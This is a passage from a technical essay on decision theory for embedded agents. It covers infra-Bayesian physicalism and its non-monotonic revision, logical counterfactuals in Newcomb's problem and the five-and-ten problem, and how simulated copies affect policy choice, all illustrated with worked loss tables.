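Kosoy and Appel also ask how much damage the principle would do if an AI learned a user's loss function and then minimised its physicalist version. In a toy case where the user's loss is defined over a cellular automaton, like the glider-lover's, they argue that the result would be close to what the user wants in all probable scenarios. The AI would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and a future worse than destruction, but something has probably already gone terribly wrong if those are the only options left. It could also go wrong by creating several disconnected worlds, some of them bad. It usually has no incentive to do this, but it might if it had to compromise between users, because it could then give each of them a world. One user's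 world might contain atrocities against another, and these would not increase the AI's loss. Kosoy and Appel say that the question needs more careful analysis and that they could easily have overlooked other failures.

About a year after the article appeared, Kosoy wrote that she had found no new problems with the framework, and that the conflict between the monotonicity principle and human preferences was still the strongest objection to it. Every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. She still regarded the theory as her best guess about how an agent should reason when it is part of the universe it studies. A commenter offered an evolutionary explanation of the conflict, which he or she admitted was speculative. On this account, our ancestors needed an overwhelming aversion to certain kinds of suffering, and as a side effect this aversion can make people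 prefer not to exist. Even if this is true, an evolutionary origin doesn't show that the preference is a mistake, since evolution also gave us the desire to live.

### Removing the principle

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which Marcus Ogren published in April 2025, takes the second of these routes and changes the mathematics. It defines a computationalist hypothesis directly as an imprecise belief about pairs (y, α), without going through physical states. The belief must meet two conditions like the bridge transform's. First, y must belong to α. Second, applying any function s to y and deleting whatever falls outside α must give a result that is still in the belief.

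The second condition prevents an agent from being certain about the output of a program that nobody has run. Suppose there are three computational universes, and the belief allows universe 1 to be the true one with α = {1, 2, 3}. It must then also allow universe 2 and universe 3 to each be the true one with the same α. A belief may contain (1, {1}) without allowing any alternative, because physics then determines the answer.

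Unlike the 2021 transform, these conditions don't require the belief to include smaller sets α. In the 2021 theory, applying the transform to a belief about (y, α) that it has already produced returns the same belief, whereas the new conditions require only that the result contain the original belief. An agent can therefore believe that a program is not running. By Corollary 1, every computationalist hypothesis is the result of applying the conservative bridge transform to some belief about programs and physical states, so a designer who starts with physics can still obtain every such hypothesis.

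Suppose the donor has total uncertainty about whether the boy's life would go well. She compares a universe in which a computer runs the life and displays the result with one in which nothing depends on the program. Her table gives these worst-case losses:

| | A computer runs the life | Nothing depends on the program |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal (2021) transform | 10 | 10 |
| Conservative transform | 10 | 5 |

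Under the conservative transform, she has a reason to stop the computer from starting, but under the liberal one she doesn't, because the life might be running somewhere anyway.

The change also lets an agent object to what happens inside a mind, including its own. Suppose a powerful AI predicts how someone would react to torture by simulating that person in full detail. Writers on AI call this mindcrime, because the simulated person may really suffer. A 2021 physicalist can't count such a simulation as a loss. Ogren's agent can, whether the simulation runs in a brain, on a supercomputer or in the agent's own thoughts. It can also use rough rules to narrow down the result without running the whole computation.

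Selfish agents also get more options. Ogren writes that the old requirement had limited the theory to agents that care only about their best-off copy. This seems too strong, since Kosoy's sum over programs also satisfies that requirement. But a copy's suffering can now count against the agent, which the old requirement ruled out. If one copy sees sun and then rain and another sees rain twice, the two-day agent can now use the average loss of 1.5 or the worst-off copy's loss of 2, instead of the best-off copy's loss of 1.

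Ogren also proves that intersections, mixtures and convex hulls of computationalist hypotheses are themselves computationalist hypotheses, and regards this as weak evidence that the definition is natural. Kosoy made a similar point when she proposed the change, since not all of these operations preserve the 2021 condition.

### What the change costs

The conservative transform assumes that a program isn't running unless the hypothesis gives a reason why it must be. People usually think about distant or invisible computations this way, but it turns ignorance into confidence. Suppose a belief allows every combination of outputs and physical states, so that the agent knows nothing about how programs and physics are related. The liberal transform then allows everything. The conservative transform yields the belief that programs and physics have no connection at all, as Ogren points out in a footnote.

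Under the 2021 theory, learning can only lower the agent's loss. With the conservative transform, learning can add possibilities, as it did with the lamp on the timer, and so raise the loss. If the donor works out that the boy's program returns 1 in the universe where nothing depends on it, α becomes {1} and her loss rises from 5 to 10.

This can be defended, because working out the answer is a physical process, and if the donor has run the program in her head, the boy has lived his painful life there. But her loss also rises because the program returns only a single digit, so knowing the digit is the same as running the program. If the program returned a full record of the life, she could learn that the life was painful without knowing the rest of the record. The designer's choice of outputs therefore determines how much an agent can learn before it does harm.

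Ogren notes that fear of mindcrime may interfere with an agent's learning, and suggests that the agent might have to accept a little of the risk, for instance by not caring about simulations on one trusted computer. This would make learning easier but remove some of the protection for simulated people.

The quantum results also need rechecking, because several of their proofs rely on monotonicity. Ogren hopes someone will find a list of requirements that only one bridge transform satisfies, which would show whether the conservative version is right or there is a better definition.

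Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle still expresses something true about learning, even in the new version. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't learn with confidence that a program is not running, and this limits what anyone can prove about how well such agents learn. If the donor stops the computer before it starts, she may believe the boy's painful life isn't running anywhere, but no observation could confirm it.

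## Supposing that the agent acts otherwise

An agent choosing between two acts must work out what would follow from each. But in both theories the agent is a program, S, and a program returns only one output on a given input. If S returns "take one box", then the statement "S returns 'take both'" is as false as 7 × 9 = 64. While it deliberates, the agent doesn't know which option is impossible, and it must put a value on both.

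A textbook agent avoids this problem because its environment is a function that gives a result for any act. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of their own environment, starts from the observation that these agents have no such function. The agent's program is part of the world, so if its output were different, a fact of arithmetic would be different too, and it isn't obvious what else should change.

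### What P_Y has to supply

Dai leaves this to mathematical intuition, which has to supply P_Y even for outputs that S never returns. Newcomb's problem shows how much the intuition has to supply. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor is right 99% of the time, the transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing.

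The world program for this problem runs the predictor on S's code, fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, runs S and pays out. P_Y should give a full opaque box probability 0.99 if S outputs "one box" and 0.01 if S outputs "both boxes". The expected payoffs are then $990,000 and $11,000, so the agent takes one box. The hard part is assigning these probabilities with mathematical intuition, which means establishing that the predictor's output varies with S's, estimating how closely, and treating the $1,000 as fixed.

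One of these distributions covers only runs that never happen, so no run of the program can test it. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use "counterpossible" for suppositions that logic rules out, which are more often called "logical counterfactuals" in this literature.

Conditioning a single distribution over histories on S returning Y is an obvious way to define P_Y, but it fails when the agent knows enough about itself. Such an agent gives probability zero to any act it won't take, which leaves the conditional probability undefined, as Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. Giving every act a small probability makes the conditional probability defined, but it can still make the best act look worse than it is. They imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a poor act and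 will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. If it takes the best act, it has probably been damaged and should pay a large sum to have itself reset. The best act therefore looks expensive, although choosing it wouldn't cause any damage.

Causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, changes the act and its effects and holds everything else fixed. The predictor has already left, so the contents of the opaque box stay the same, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000. Dai's answer requires changing the algorithm's output and everything that logically depends on it.

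Soares and Fallenstein consider representing the supposition that the agent acts otherwise with a graph that has a node for the agent's algorithm and arrows to whatever depends on it. Nobody knows how to draw such a graph in general. The predictor's copy of the agent may be in another programming language, or deliberately obscured. An opponent may copy the agent's move 80% of the time and do the opposite otherwise. Other programs may depend on a rough model of the agent without ever referring to it.

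Yudkowsky and Soares require the graph as an input. They would prefer an operation that takes any logical sentence and revises the agent's beliefs to fit it, which would let one ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They write that it isn't clear how to define such an operation. They think deducing such dependencies from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

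### The five-and-ten problem

Logic seems to make the graph unnecessary. If the world is a program, the agent can search for proofs of statements such as "if S returns Y, the payoff is 10". Soares and Fallenstein describe an algorithm that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, tries every available policy for each one, and returns the first policy that provably leads to the outcome being considered. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The algorithm is meant to define the best choice, and it can't run on a real computer because it would have to determine whether a proof exists.

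This approach is attractive because it doesn't require finding the agent's copies. In one of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a blackmailer has read the agent's source code and attacks only if the agent will pay. There is a proof that refusing leads to no attack, but no proof that paying leads to no attack, so the algorithm refuses.

The trouble is that, in logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, whatever B is. In the standard illustration, the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It searches for a proof that taking the five pays x and taking the ten pays y. If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten.

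This agent can end up with the five. Let F be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0".

1. Suppose F has a proof. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of F is true. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the ten.
3. So if F has a proof, F is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this.
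4. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, axioms of this kind that prove "if F has a proof, then F is true" also prove F.
5. F therefore has a proof, and the agent takes the five, provided its search is long enough to find it.

F is true because the agent doesn't take the ten. But F gives no information about what the ten is worth, and the agent uses it as if it did. Vladimir Slepnev constructed a concrete agent that makes this mistake even though its proof system is sound.

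Soares and Fallenstein find a related fault when their algorithm evaluates another program. Suppose High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1, and the program being evaluated always returns Low. One can prove from the axioms that it doesn't return Med, and therefore also that if it returns Med, the payoff is 3. A search that reaches Med before High then recommends Med. Soares and Fallenstein wonder what it would mean for such a program to choose High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent.

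### Repairs

The algorithm does better when it evaluates itself. If it could prove that it won't choose some policy, it could also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome, so it would choose the policy. Soares and Fallenstein, who credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with the analysis, conclude that no such proof exists as long as the axioms are consistent. The "chicken rule" builds in this behavior directly by making an agent take any act that it proves it won't take.

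The method's remaining weakness is that it needs proofs. No proof establishes what the agent will receive from a predictor that is wrong 1% of the time. Even where proofs exist, being able to find them can be a handicap. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which a human and the agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human reasons that such a good predictor will give way, and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, so it gets $1 and the human gets $9.

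Replacing proofs with probabilities brings back the original fault. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market in which simple programs bet on them. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how a trader in this market can make a good act look bad. The agent then avoids the act, so the bets on what would follow from it are never settled. The trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round.

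One attempted fix has the agent occasionally choose an act at random, so that it has some data about the acts it normally avoids. But this data can mislead the agent. Suppose Newcomb's predictor can foresee the agent's deliberate choices but not its random ones. An agent that normally takes both boxes will then find the opaque box empty whenever it randomly takes only that one, and will conclude that taking one box pays nothing.

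Scott Garrabrant suggested that, roughly, a genuine consequence of a false supposition should have a much shorter proof from that supposition than its negation has. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe in which act 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and any other act pays 5. Consider an agent that takes act 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that act 1 pays 10. If the agent takes act 1, then Peano arithmetic proves that act 1 pays 10. It also proves that the agent takes act 1, since it can verify a finished computation. It therefore proves that the payoff is 10, and hence that it is itself consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can prove this only if it is inconsistent, so the payoff is 0. This argument is a short proof that act 1 pays 0, yet almost everyone believes that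 arithmetic is consistent and that act 1 would have paid 10.

### Keeping one's own output open

Kosoy and Appel's agent doesn't derive anything from a false supposition. Its hypothesis Θ already contains possibilities in which its program returns one thing and possibilities in which the program returns another. To evaluate an act a, the agent keeps only the contributions in Θ that give zero weight to every computational universe in which its program doesn't return a. The loss of the act is the worst case over what remains:

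loss(a) = max Σ θ(y, x) f(y, x), over the θ in Θ with θ(y, x) = 0 whenever the program doesn't return a in y.

Kosoy and Appel write this as the intersection Θ ∩ ⊤_A, where A is the set of pairs in which the program returns a. The set ⊤_A contains all contributions with no weight outside A, which amounts to total uncertainty within A.

In the five-and-ten problem, Θ allows the pairs (five, $5) and (ten, $10) and every mixture of the two. If the loss is 10 minus the payoff, taking the five loses 5 and taking the ten loses 0, so the agent takes the ten. The method can't go wrong in the way the proof search did, because a computational universe is only a table of outputs. An entry may contradict arithmetic, but the agent doesn't use it as a premise to derive anything else.

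In the full theory, the agent applies the bridge transform first and makes the supposition afterwards. If it made the supposition first, it would narrow Θ to the computational universes in which the agent does a, and by Proposition 2.14 this would narrow every set α of manifest facts in the same way. All the members of α would then agree on the agent's output, so the supposition alone would make the agent's program count as running, even if the universe were an empty box.

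If the agent can receive several inputs, it has to suppose a whole policy, and Kosoy and Appel give a naive and a fair way of doing this. Newcomb's problem as described here has only one decision, so a policy is just an act.

### Newcomb's problem with numbers

Let the loss be $1,001,000, the largest possible payoff, minus what the agent receives. For simplicity, it depends directly on the agent's choice and the contents of the opaque box. (A physicalist's loss should depend on y and α, but the transform leaves the joint belief about outputs and physics as it was.)

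| | Full | Empty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance if the program returns "one box" | 0.99 | 0.01 | |
| Loss from taking one box | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 11,000 |
| Chance if the program returns "both" | 0.01 | 0.99 | |
| Loss from taking both | 0 | 1,000,000 | 990,000 |

The agent has total uncertainty about its own output, so Θ contains every mixture of the two cases and everything smaller than a mixture. If a mixture gives "one box" a weight of p, deleting its "both" part leaves a contribution that is also in Θ and has an expected loss of 11,000p. Supposing that the agent takes one box keeps these contributions for every p from 0 to 1. The worst of them has p = 1, so taking one box has a loss of 11,000, or an expected payoff of $990,000. The same calculation for taking both gives a loss of 990,000, or an expected payoff of $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

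The calculation gives the right answer only because losses are never negative. If the loss were minus the payoff, the mixtures for one box would have losses of −990,000p, and the worst would be 0, at p = 0. Taking both would also score 0, so the agent would have no reason to prefer either. Subtracting the payoff from $1,001,000 keeps every loss nonnegative, so missing mass never raises a case's loss.

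### When the agent is already sure

However, missing mass can make a case look better, which matters if the agent has a precise belief about its own choice. Suppose it is certain that it will take both boxes. Θ then contains one distribution with all its weight on "both", along with the contributions below it. If the agent supposes that it takes one box, only the empty contribution remains. Its loss is 0, which is lower than the loss of any outcome the agent could reach by taking one box. Kosoy calls this result "Nirvana".

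| The agent's belief about its choice | Loss for one box | Loss for both |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 11,000 | 990,000 |
| Certain of both | 0 | 990,000 |
| Certain of one box | 11,000 | 0 |
| 99% sure of one box | 10,890 | 9,900 |

The score for each act is its expected loss multiplied by the probability that the agent performs it, so an unlikely act looks good even if its expected loss is high. An agent that is certain it will take both boxes therefore takes one, which happens to be a good choice but is made for a bad reason. An agent that is certain it will take one box takes both. Even 99% confidence is enough to cause this problem.

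Dividing each score by the mass that remains would restore 11,000 and 990,000 in the last row. But this is conditional probability again, so it is undefined when the remaining mass is zero, and it brings back the cosmic-ray problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a note that an agent using conditional probabilities takes one box unless it starts out certain that it will take both.

The zero-mass failure is the reverse of the five-and-ten failure. The proof-based agent undervalues the act it won't take because of a spurious proof, whereas an agent with a precise belief overvalues it. The latter resembles an agent with the chicken rule, which also does whatever it has proved it won't do. This limits what a physicalist can find out about itself. No reliable procedure could tell the agent, before it acted, that it was going to take one box, because it would then take both.

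Kosoy answers that an agent must have Knightian uncertainty about its own future behaviour for counterfactuals to mean anything. It also needs such uncertainty about a program before it can sensibly ask whether the universe runs that program. The uncertainty has to be complete. Suppose Θ allows the probability of taking one box to be anything from 0.2 to 0.9. Taking both boxes then scores 0.9 × 11,000 = 9,900, and taking one box scores 0.8 × 990,000 = 792,000. The agent still chooses well, but both scores are too low, by different amounts.

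A single overconfident hypothesis in the prior can change a close decision. Suppose act A loses 10 and act B loses 11. The agent gives a weight of 0.9 to a hypothesis that leaves its choice open and 0.1 to one that is certain it will do A. Act A scores 10 under both hypotheses. Act B scores 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, because the overconfident hypothesis contributes nothing, so the agent picks B, the worse act. Doing B refutes the overconfident hypothesis, and a learning agent would lose the extra 1 only until it had discarded every such hypothesis. But the method isn't safe with every prior.

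### Where the links come from

Given Θ, Kosoy and Appel's rule is exact and never requires the agent to reason from a contradiction. In the calculation above, however, Θ already contained the fact that the opaque box is full 99% of the time if the agent's program returns "one box". Dai's mathematical intuition had to produce the same fact.

The agent's choice can depend on which combinations of outputs Θ allows. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box exactly when a program Q returns "one box". Θ now describes the outputs of two programs, the agent's own and Q. If Θ allows all four combinations of outputs, the worst case for either act is that Q returns "both" and the opaque box is empty. Taking one box then loses 1,001,000 and taking both loses 1,000,000, so the agent takes both. If Θ allows only matching outputs, taking one box loses 1,000 and taking both still loses 1,000,000, so the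 agent takes one.

Q might even be the agent's own code with the variables renamed. Anyone comparing the two texts could see that their outputs must match. But the definitions treat a program only as a name with an output attached, and its text doesn't restrict that output, so the hypothesis has to link the two outputs.

An agent that isn't sure whether there is a link can weigh the two cases. Let w be the weight it gives to a hypothesis in which Q matches its choice 99% of the time, with the rest on the hypothesis that allows all four combinations. Taking one box is better by $979,000 under the first and worse by $1,000 under the second, so the agent takes one box if w is more than about 0.001. The threshold is this low because the transparent box holds so little. If that box held $900,000, taking one box would be better by only $80,000 under the first hypothesis and worse by $900,000 under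 the second, so the agent would take one box only if w were more than about 0.92.

Kosoy and Appel expect an agent to learn such links, in part by running programs. They give it a computer and assume a relation C between the agent's possible lives and computational universes. A life in which the agent runs a program and the screen shows 1 is consistent only with computational universes in which the program returns 1. The agent could run Q on a hundred situations it has faced before and compare the answers with what it did. If 99 of them match, hypotheses that link Q to its own program have predicted well. (Running Q on the present question would reveal what is in the box, which changes the problem.) Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesianism handles logical uncertainty to some extent by itself, and better when the agent has a computer to experiment with. She calls the combination Turing reinforcement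 learning and says it was the starting point for physicalism.

The agent can still reason about code in this framework by running a program that searches for proofs. But its hypotheses must also include the agreement between the search's answers and what other programs do, or the agent must learn of that agreement from experience.

Records of other people's choices may be misleading evidence about links between an agent's own choice and an outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an imaginary world in which a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers get cancer far more often, but someone deciding whether to smoke can't change whether she has the lesion. A physicalist agent would need to know whether the chance of cancer varies with the output of its own program, and data on other people's habits isn't enough to determine that. Its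 own past choices would be better evidence, but if the decision comes up only once, it has to rely on its prior.

Kosoy argues for learning the links instead of working them out from code. She told Filan that if a predictor simulates the agent, the agent can't also simulate the predictor. Dai's agent is supposed to look inside a program that may contain a complete copy of the agent and much else, so the agent could never finish running it. An imprecise hypothesis needs to describe only the part that matters, such as how often the predictor is right, and can leave the rest open.

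In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism solves Newcomb's problem and a very large class of similar ones in a completely formal way, whereas nobody had fully formalised updateless decision theory. This fairly describes the calculation, but Yudkowsky and Soares can also calculate formally if they are given a graph. In Kosoy's approach, an ordinary hypothesis takes the place of the graph, and evidence can support or undermine it. But there is still no learning theory for physicalist agents, so there is no proof that they would learn the right hypothesis.

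A critic of infra-Bayesianism complained in an online discussion that it doesn't require agents to respect logic, for instance by giving probability zero to contradictions. Kosoy asked for a case in which an infra-Bayesian agent would do badly as a result. The critic didn't think he could provide one. He expected such agents to handle puzzles about provability by discarding whichever hypotheses failed, but objected that this would give us no insight into the correct reasoning. That is a mild objection for someone who wants an agent that chooses well, but a more serious one for someone who wanted to know what "if S returned Y" means, because Kosoy's agent never needs to answer that question.

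Another commenter argued that the theory captures the statistics of a problem but not its internals. He cited a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, in which the predictor puts in the $1,000,000 only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the money, would leave the $1,000 behind. Infra-Bayesian agents fail on this problem without awkward additions, because they represent a predictor's accuracy by giving zero mass to histories in which it is wrong. An agent that sees an empty box never shows what it would have done with a full one, so if the predictor wrongly left the box empty, no history reveals the error.

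Kosoy replied that the structure of an infra-Bayesian hypothesis mirrors the structure of the problem. She therefore expected the amount of experience an agent needs to grow with the problem's complexity and to be far less than pure trial and error would require, but she gave no theorem for this. She granted that the objection was partly right, because an agent's beliefs have to take a form it can learn and can't be a system of logical relationships supplied from outside. The discussion was about infra-Bayesian agents in general. A physicalist hypothesis can at least represent the missing link, because a computational universe specifies what the agent's program returns on every input, including a full box that it never sees.

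## Simulated copies and false memories

Dai's agent and Kosoy and Appel's agent both choose a whole policy, with an output for every possible history, before any input arrives. Suppose a laboratory runs the agent's program on an invented history. Dai's agent treats that run like any other, so its choice of policy determines what the run returns. For Kosoy and Appel's agent, the choice of policy determines what the run returns only if the universe also ran the program on the earlier steps of that history.

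### Which runs a policy covers

In Kosoy and Appel's setting, a history is a sequence of acts and observations that ends with an observation. Let G be the agent's code, and let G^y(h) be the act that G returns on history h in the computational universe y. To evaluate a policy π, the agent keeps the part of its belief that lies on a certain set of pairs (y, α) and takes the worst-case loss over what remains, as it does for a single act. There are two competing definitions of this set.

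The naive one is Definition 1.4, which Kosoy and Appel take from updateless decision theory:

C_naive(π) = all pairs (y, α) such that G^y(h) = π(h) for every history h.

Their own is Definition 1.5. It starts with a set H(y, α) of histories that the agent answers for. A history h belongs to H(y, α) if it meets two conditions:

1. Wherever h records an act a after an earlier history g, G^y′(g) = a for every y′ in α.
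2. h is the beginning of some complete life that is consistent with y, given what the agent's computer displays in that life.

The fair set is then

C_fair(π) = all pairs (y, α) such that G^y(h) = π(h) for every history h in H(y, α).

The first condition requires that the universe ran the code at each earlier step of the history and that the code returned the act the history records. Kosoy told Filan informally that she takes responsibility for what she does in a mental state if a continuous sequence of memories leads to it. The continuity is logical, so a person who wakes from a general anaesthetic with memories that carry on from the same point has a continuous history, because the hours in between add nothing to the sequence. A history fails this condition if somebody starts the program in the middle of a past it never went through, or if it contains an act that the program would not have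 chosen.

The second condition rules out faulty screens, so the agent's plan for what to do after seeing a program's output affects only the computational universes in which the program really has that output.

Neither condition checks the latest observation, unless that observation comes from the computer. If someone adds one false observation to the end of the agent's true history and runs the code on the result, the policy still covers that run.

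### An answer that earns no credit

Suppose an agent presses button 0, which pays 20, or button 1, which pays nothing. Whatever it presses, a stranger also runs its code on the history "I pressed 1, and a bell rang", and pays the agent 10 if that run answers b and nothing if it answers a. The agent knows this but has complete Knightian uncertainty about its own code. Its loss is 30 minus its total payoff. In terms of payoffs, the worst cases are:

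| First act | Answer on "I pressed 1" | Naive rule | Fair rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | b | 30 | 20 |
| 0 | a | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | b | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0 |

The updateless agent presses 0 and answers b. Under the fair rule, the first two policies tie. The stranger's history records the act 1, but the code returns 0 at the start, so the history fails condition 1 and the policy doesn't constrain the run. The remaining belief includes cases in which the run answers a, and the agent judges by those. It might still answer b and collect the 10, but its calculation doesn't favour doing so.

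The fair rule can also distort the first act. If button 0 gives only 5, both policies that press it score 5, while pressing 1 and answering b scores 10. The agent therefore presses 1, the worse button, because this makes the stranger's history true and the rule then credits the agent with the answer. It ends up with 10, although pressing 0 and answering b would have given it 15.

A defender of the updateless choice can reply that the 10 is real money. The stranger runs the code, the payment depends on the answer, and in Dai's theory the world program contains one more call to S. If the fair agent could change its own code before the stranger copied it, it would pay almost 10 to install the answer b, because the new code would then be an ordinary effect of something it had actually done. An agent that wants to be replaced by one with a different decision rule is not reflectively consistent,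 and avoiding this was one of the main attractions of choosing a policy in advance.

### Why an agent needs to trust its memory

Kosoy and Appel accept that drawback because an agent can't learn if it takes every run into account. Kosoy told Filan that such an agent wakes up with certain memories and can't tell whether the events happened or someone is simulating it with those memories already in place.

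An agent will come to a fork in the road. Under hypothesis L, the left road is worth 10 and the right road nothing. Under hypothesis R, the values are swapped. A lamp at the start is green if L is true and red if R is true, and there is no penalty for looking at it. The sensible plan is to look, walk to the fork, and take the left road if the lamp was green and the right road if it was red. But suppose that under R a stranger also runs the agent's code on the memory "I looked, the lamp was green, I walked, I reached the fork", and pays 100 if that run takes the right road.

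If the two hypotheses have equal weight, the naive rule gives these averages for the entry under the green memory:

- Left is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, because the agent also earns 10 on red under R.
- Right is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (10 + 100) = 55.

So the agent turns right when it sees a green lamp. If L is true, it has seen conclusive evidence for L and still takes the worthless road. The same happens whenever R has more than one eleventh of the weight, and increasing the payment can bring that threshold arbitrarily close to zero. Even a free and perfectly reliable experiment therefore doesn't guarantee the agent any payoff.

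Under the fair rule, the agent turns left. If R is true, nobody ever runs the code on "I looked, the lamp was green", so the green memory at the fork includes a step that was never computed. The policy's entry for that memory therefore affects the agent's score only under L. The agent chose its policy in advance, with both hypotheses at their original weights, so it has not updated on the lamp, but it behaves as if it had.

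This protection is limited, because if the stranger also runs the code on "I looked, the lamp was green" and the code answers "walk", the chain is complete and the agent turns right again. For a physicalist, though, the memory is then no longer false, because a copy of the agent has seen a green lamp under R. Seeing green therefore does not refute R, and looking at the lamp was never a conclusive experiment. The fair rule removes only the cases in which the universe doesn't run the agent through the experience it seems to remember.

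Kosoy told Filan she expects guarantees of the following kind. If an experiment reveals which universe the agent is in and performing it adds almost nothing to the agent's loss, the total loss should be about the same as if the agent had known from the start. The same should hold for a computation that the agent can run on its own computer with few resources. She and Appel had not proved any such bound. Their article calls Definition 1.5 tentative because only one result so far supports it. That result is that C_fair(π) depends only on what π does on possible inputs, and not on histories that record an act π would not take, which is why the first two rows of the table agree. It shows that the definition ignores what it was meant to ignore, but falls far short of showing that fair agents learn. For infra-Bayesian agents in general, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*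 concludes that the general guarantees now provable are "pretty weak", though it finds it plausible that the theory brings a solution closer.

### Counterfactual mugging for a selfish physicalist

Kosoy told Filan in 2021 that agents following classical decision theories would commit in advance to paying in counterfactual mugging if they could, but need outside help to do so. A physicalist agent that follows the fair rule can pay without that help.

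A selfish physicalist also has to consider the copy that Omega simulates. Kosoy and Appel don't work through this case, so the figures here come from applying their Definition 3.1 directly. In Dai's numbers, the agent starts with a balance of 100 and the prize is 10,000. The agent sits down, sees the coin, answers Omega, reads a statement of its final balance and makes one last move, which ends its life. Its loss is 10,100 minus the balance on the statement. If the coin lands tails, Omega predicts the agent's answer by running its code on "heads". The simulated run has the same first act as the real one and differs only in its latest observation, so the agent's policy covers it.

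If the agent's policy is to pay, its loss is 10,100 on heads. On tails, the real copy receives the prize and has a loss of 0, while the simulated copy has handed over its money and is worse off. Definition 3.1 uses the best-off copy, so the loss on tails is 0 and the average is 5,050. If the policy is to refuse, the real copy's loss is 10,000 on both heads and tails. The simulated copy does no better, so the average is 10,000. The selfish physicalist therefore pays, as Dai's agent does. Each average loss equals 10,100 minus Dai's average balance for the same policy.

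The two accounts no longer agree if Omega punishes instead of rewarding. In a variant made up to test the definition, Omega still asks for 100 on heads. On tails it pays nobody and takes 10,000 from any agent it predicts would have refused. The loss is the amount lost according to the final statement, which can be anything up to 10,000. Dai's agent pays, because its average loss is 50 if it pays and 5,000 if it refuses.

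| Policy | Heads | Tails, real copy | Tails, simulated copy | Physicalist average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Refuse, simulation runs to the end | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse, simulation stops after the answer | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

In the second row, Omega lets the simulated copy read a statement and make its last move. That copy believes the coin landed heads, refuses, and then reads that it has lost nothing. It has lived a complete life with a loss of 0, so it is the best-off copy on tails, and the real copy's loss doesn't count. The selfish physicalist therefore refuses.

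In the third row, Omega switches the simulation off as soon as it has its answer, one step before the end. Definition 3.1 gives an unfinished life the loss of its worst continuation. For "heads, refuse", that continuation is a statement showing a loss of 10,000, so the simulated copy is no better off than the real one. If the policy is to pay, stopping early changes nothing, because the real copy is already the best-off one. The agent therefore pays. Its decision depends on whether Omega lets the simulation run for one more step, even though Omega makes the same prediction and takes the same money either way.

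Kosoy and Appel noticed the general problem that if somebody simulates a selfish agent in a situation that didn't occur, the agent can also incur the loss for that situation. They call this an artifact and suggest two ways to avoid it. One is to assume that Omega discontinues all its simulations and to argue from the monotonicity principle that the interrupted copies are never the best-off ones, as in the third row. The other is to give the agent a loss function that isn't selfish and counts only copies in "baseline reality". This requires a way to express in terms of y and α which copies are in baseline reality, and a computationalist might wonder why that should matter.

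Another remedy is the non-monotonic version of the theory, which lets an agent average over its copies. With a complete simulation, the loss on tails is then 50 if the agent's policy is to pay and 5,000 if it is to refuse. Averaged over heads and tails, the losses are 75 and 2,500, so the agent pays. The refusal therefore comes from counting only the best-off copy, not from the fair rule, which binds the agent to the same policy inside the simulation and outside it.

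### When physicalist and Cartesian agents agree

A selfish physicalist ought to behave like an ordinary agent when nobody is simulating it, and Kosoy and Appel prove that it does for a large class of problems. They start with a causal law W, an imprecise belief about how the environment responds to the agent, in which each response depends only on what the agent has already done. They turn W into a physicalist hypothesis by letting Φ be the set of complete lives and leaving the agent's own policy completely uncertain. By Corollary 4.3, the physicalist loss of every policy π then equals its ordinary expected loss under W, provided that W's predictions about the agent's computer are consistent with π.

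Suppose rain has a probability of 0.3 whatever the agent does, carrying an umbrella adds a loss of 1, and getting wet adds a loss of 4. An ordinary agent expects a loss of 1 if it carries the umbrella and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 if it leaves it, so it carries the umbrella. Under the physicalist hypothesis, the universe runs the agent's code on "rain" if it rains and on "sun" if it doesn't. Either way, there is one copy with one life, and under Definition 3.1 the loss is the loss from that life, so the expected losses are again 1 and 1.2.

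Now suppose that whenever it rains, a hobbyist simulates the agent through a complete sunny day. If the agent leaves the umbrella at home, there is a dry copy with a loss of 0 whether it rains or not, so leaving it scores 0 and carrying it scores 1. The hobbyist doesn't affect the rain or the agent's coat, and an ordinary agent would ignore him. Corollary 4.3 doesn't apply because the hypothesis now includes a run of the code on a history that the real agent isn't living through.

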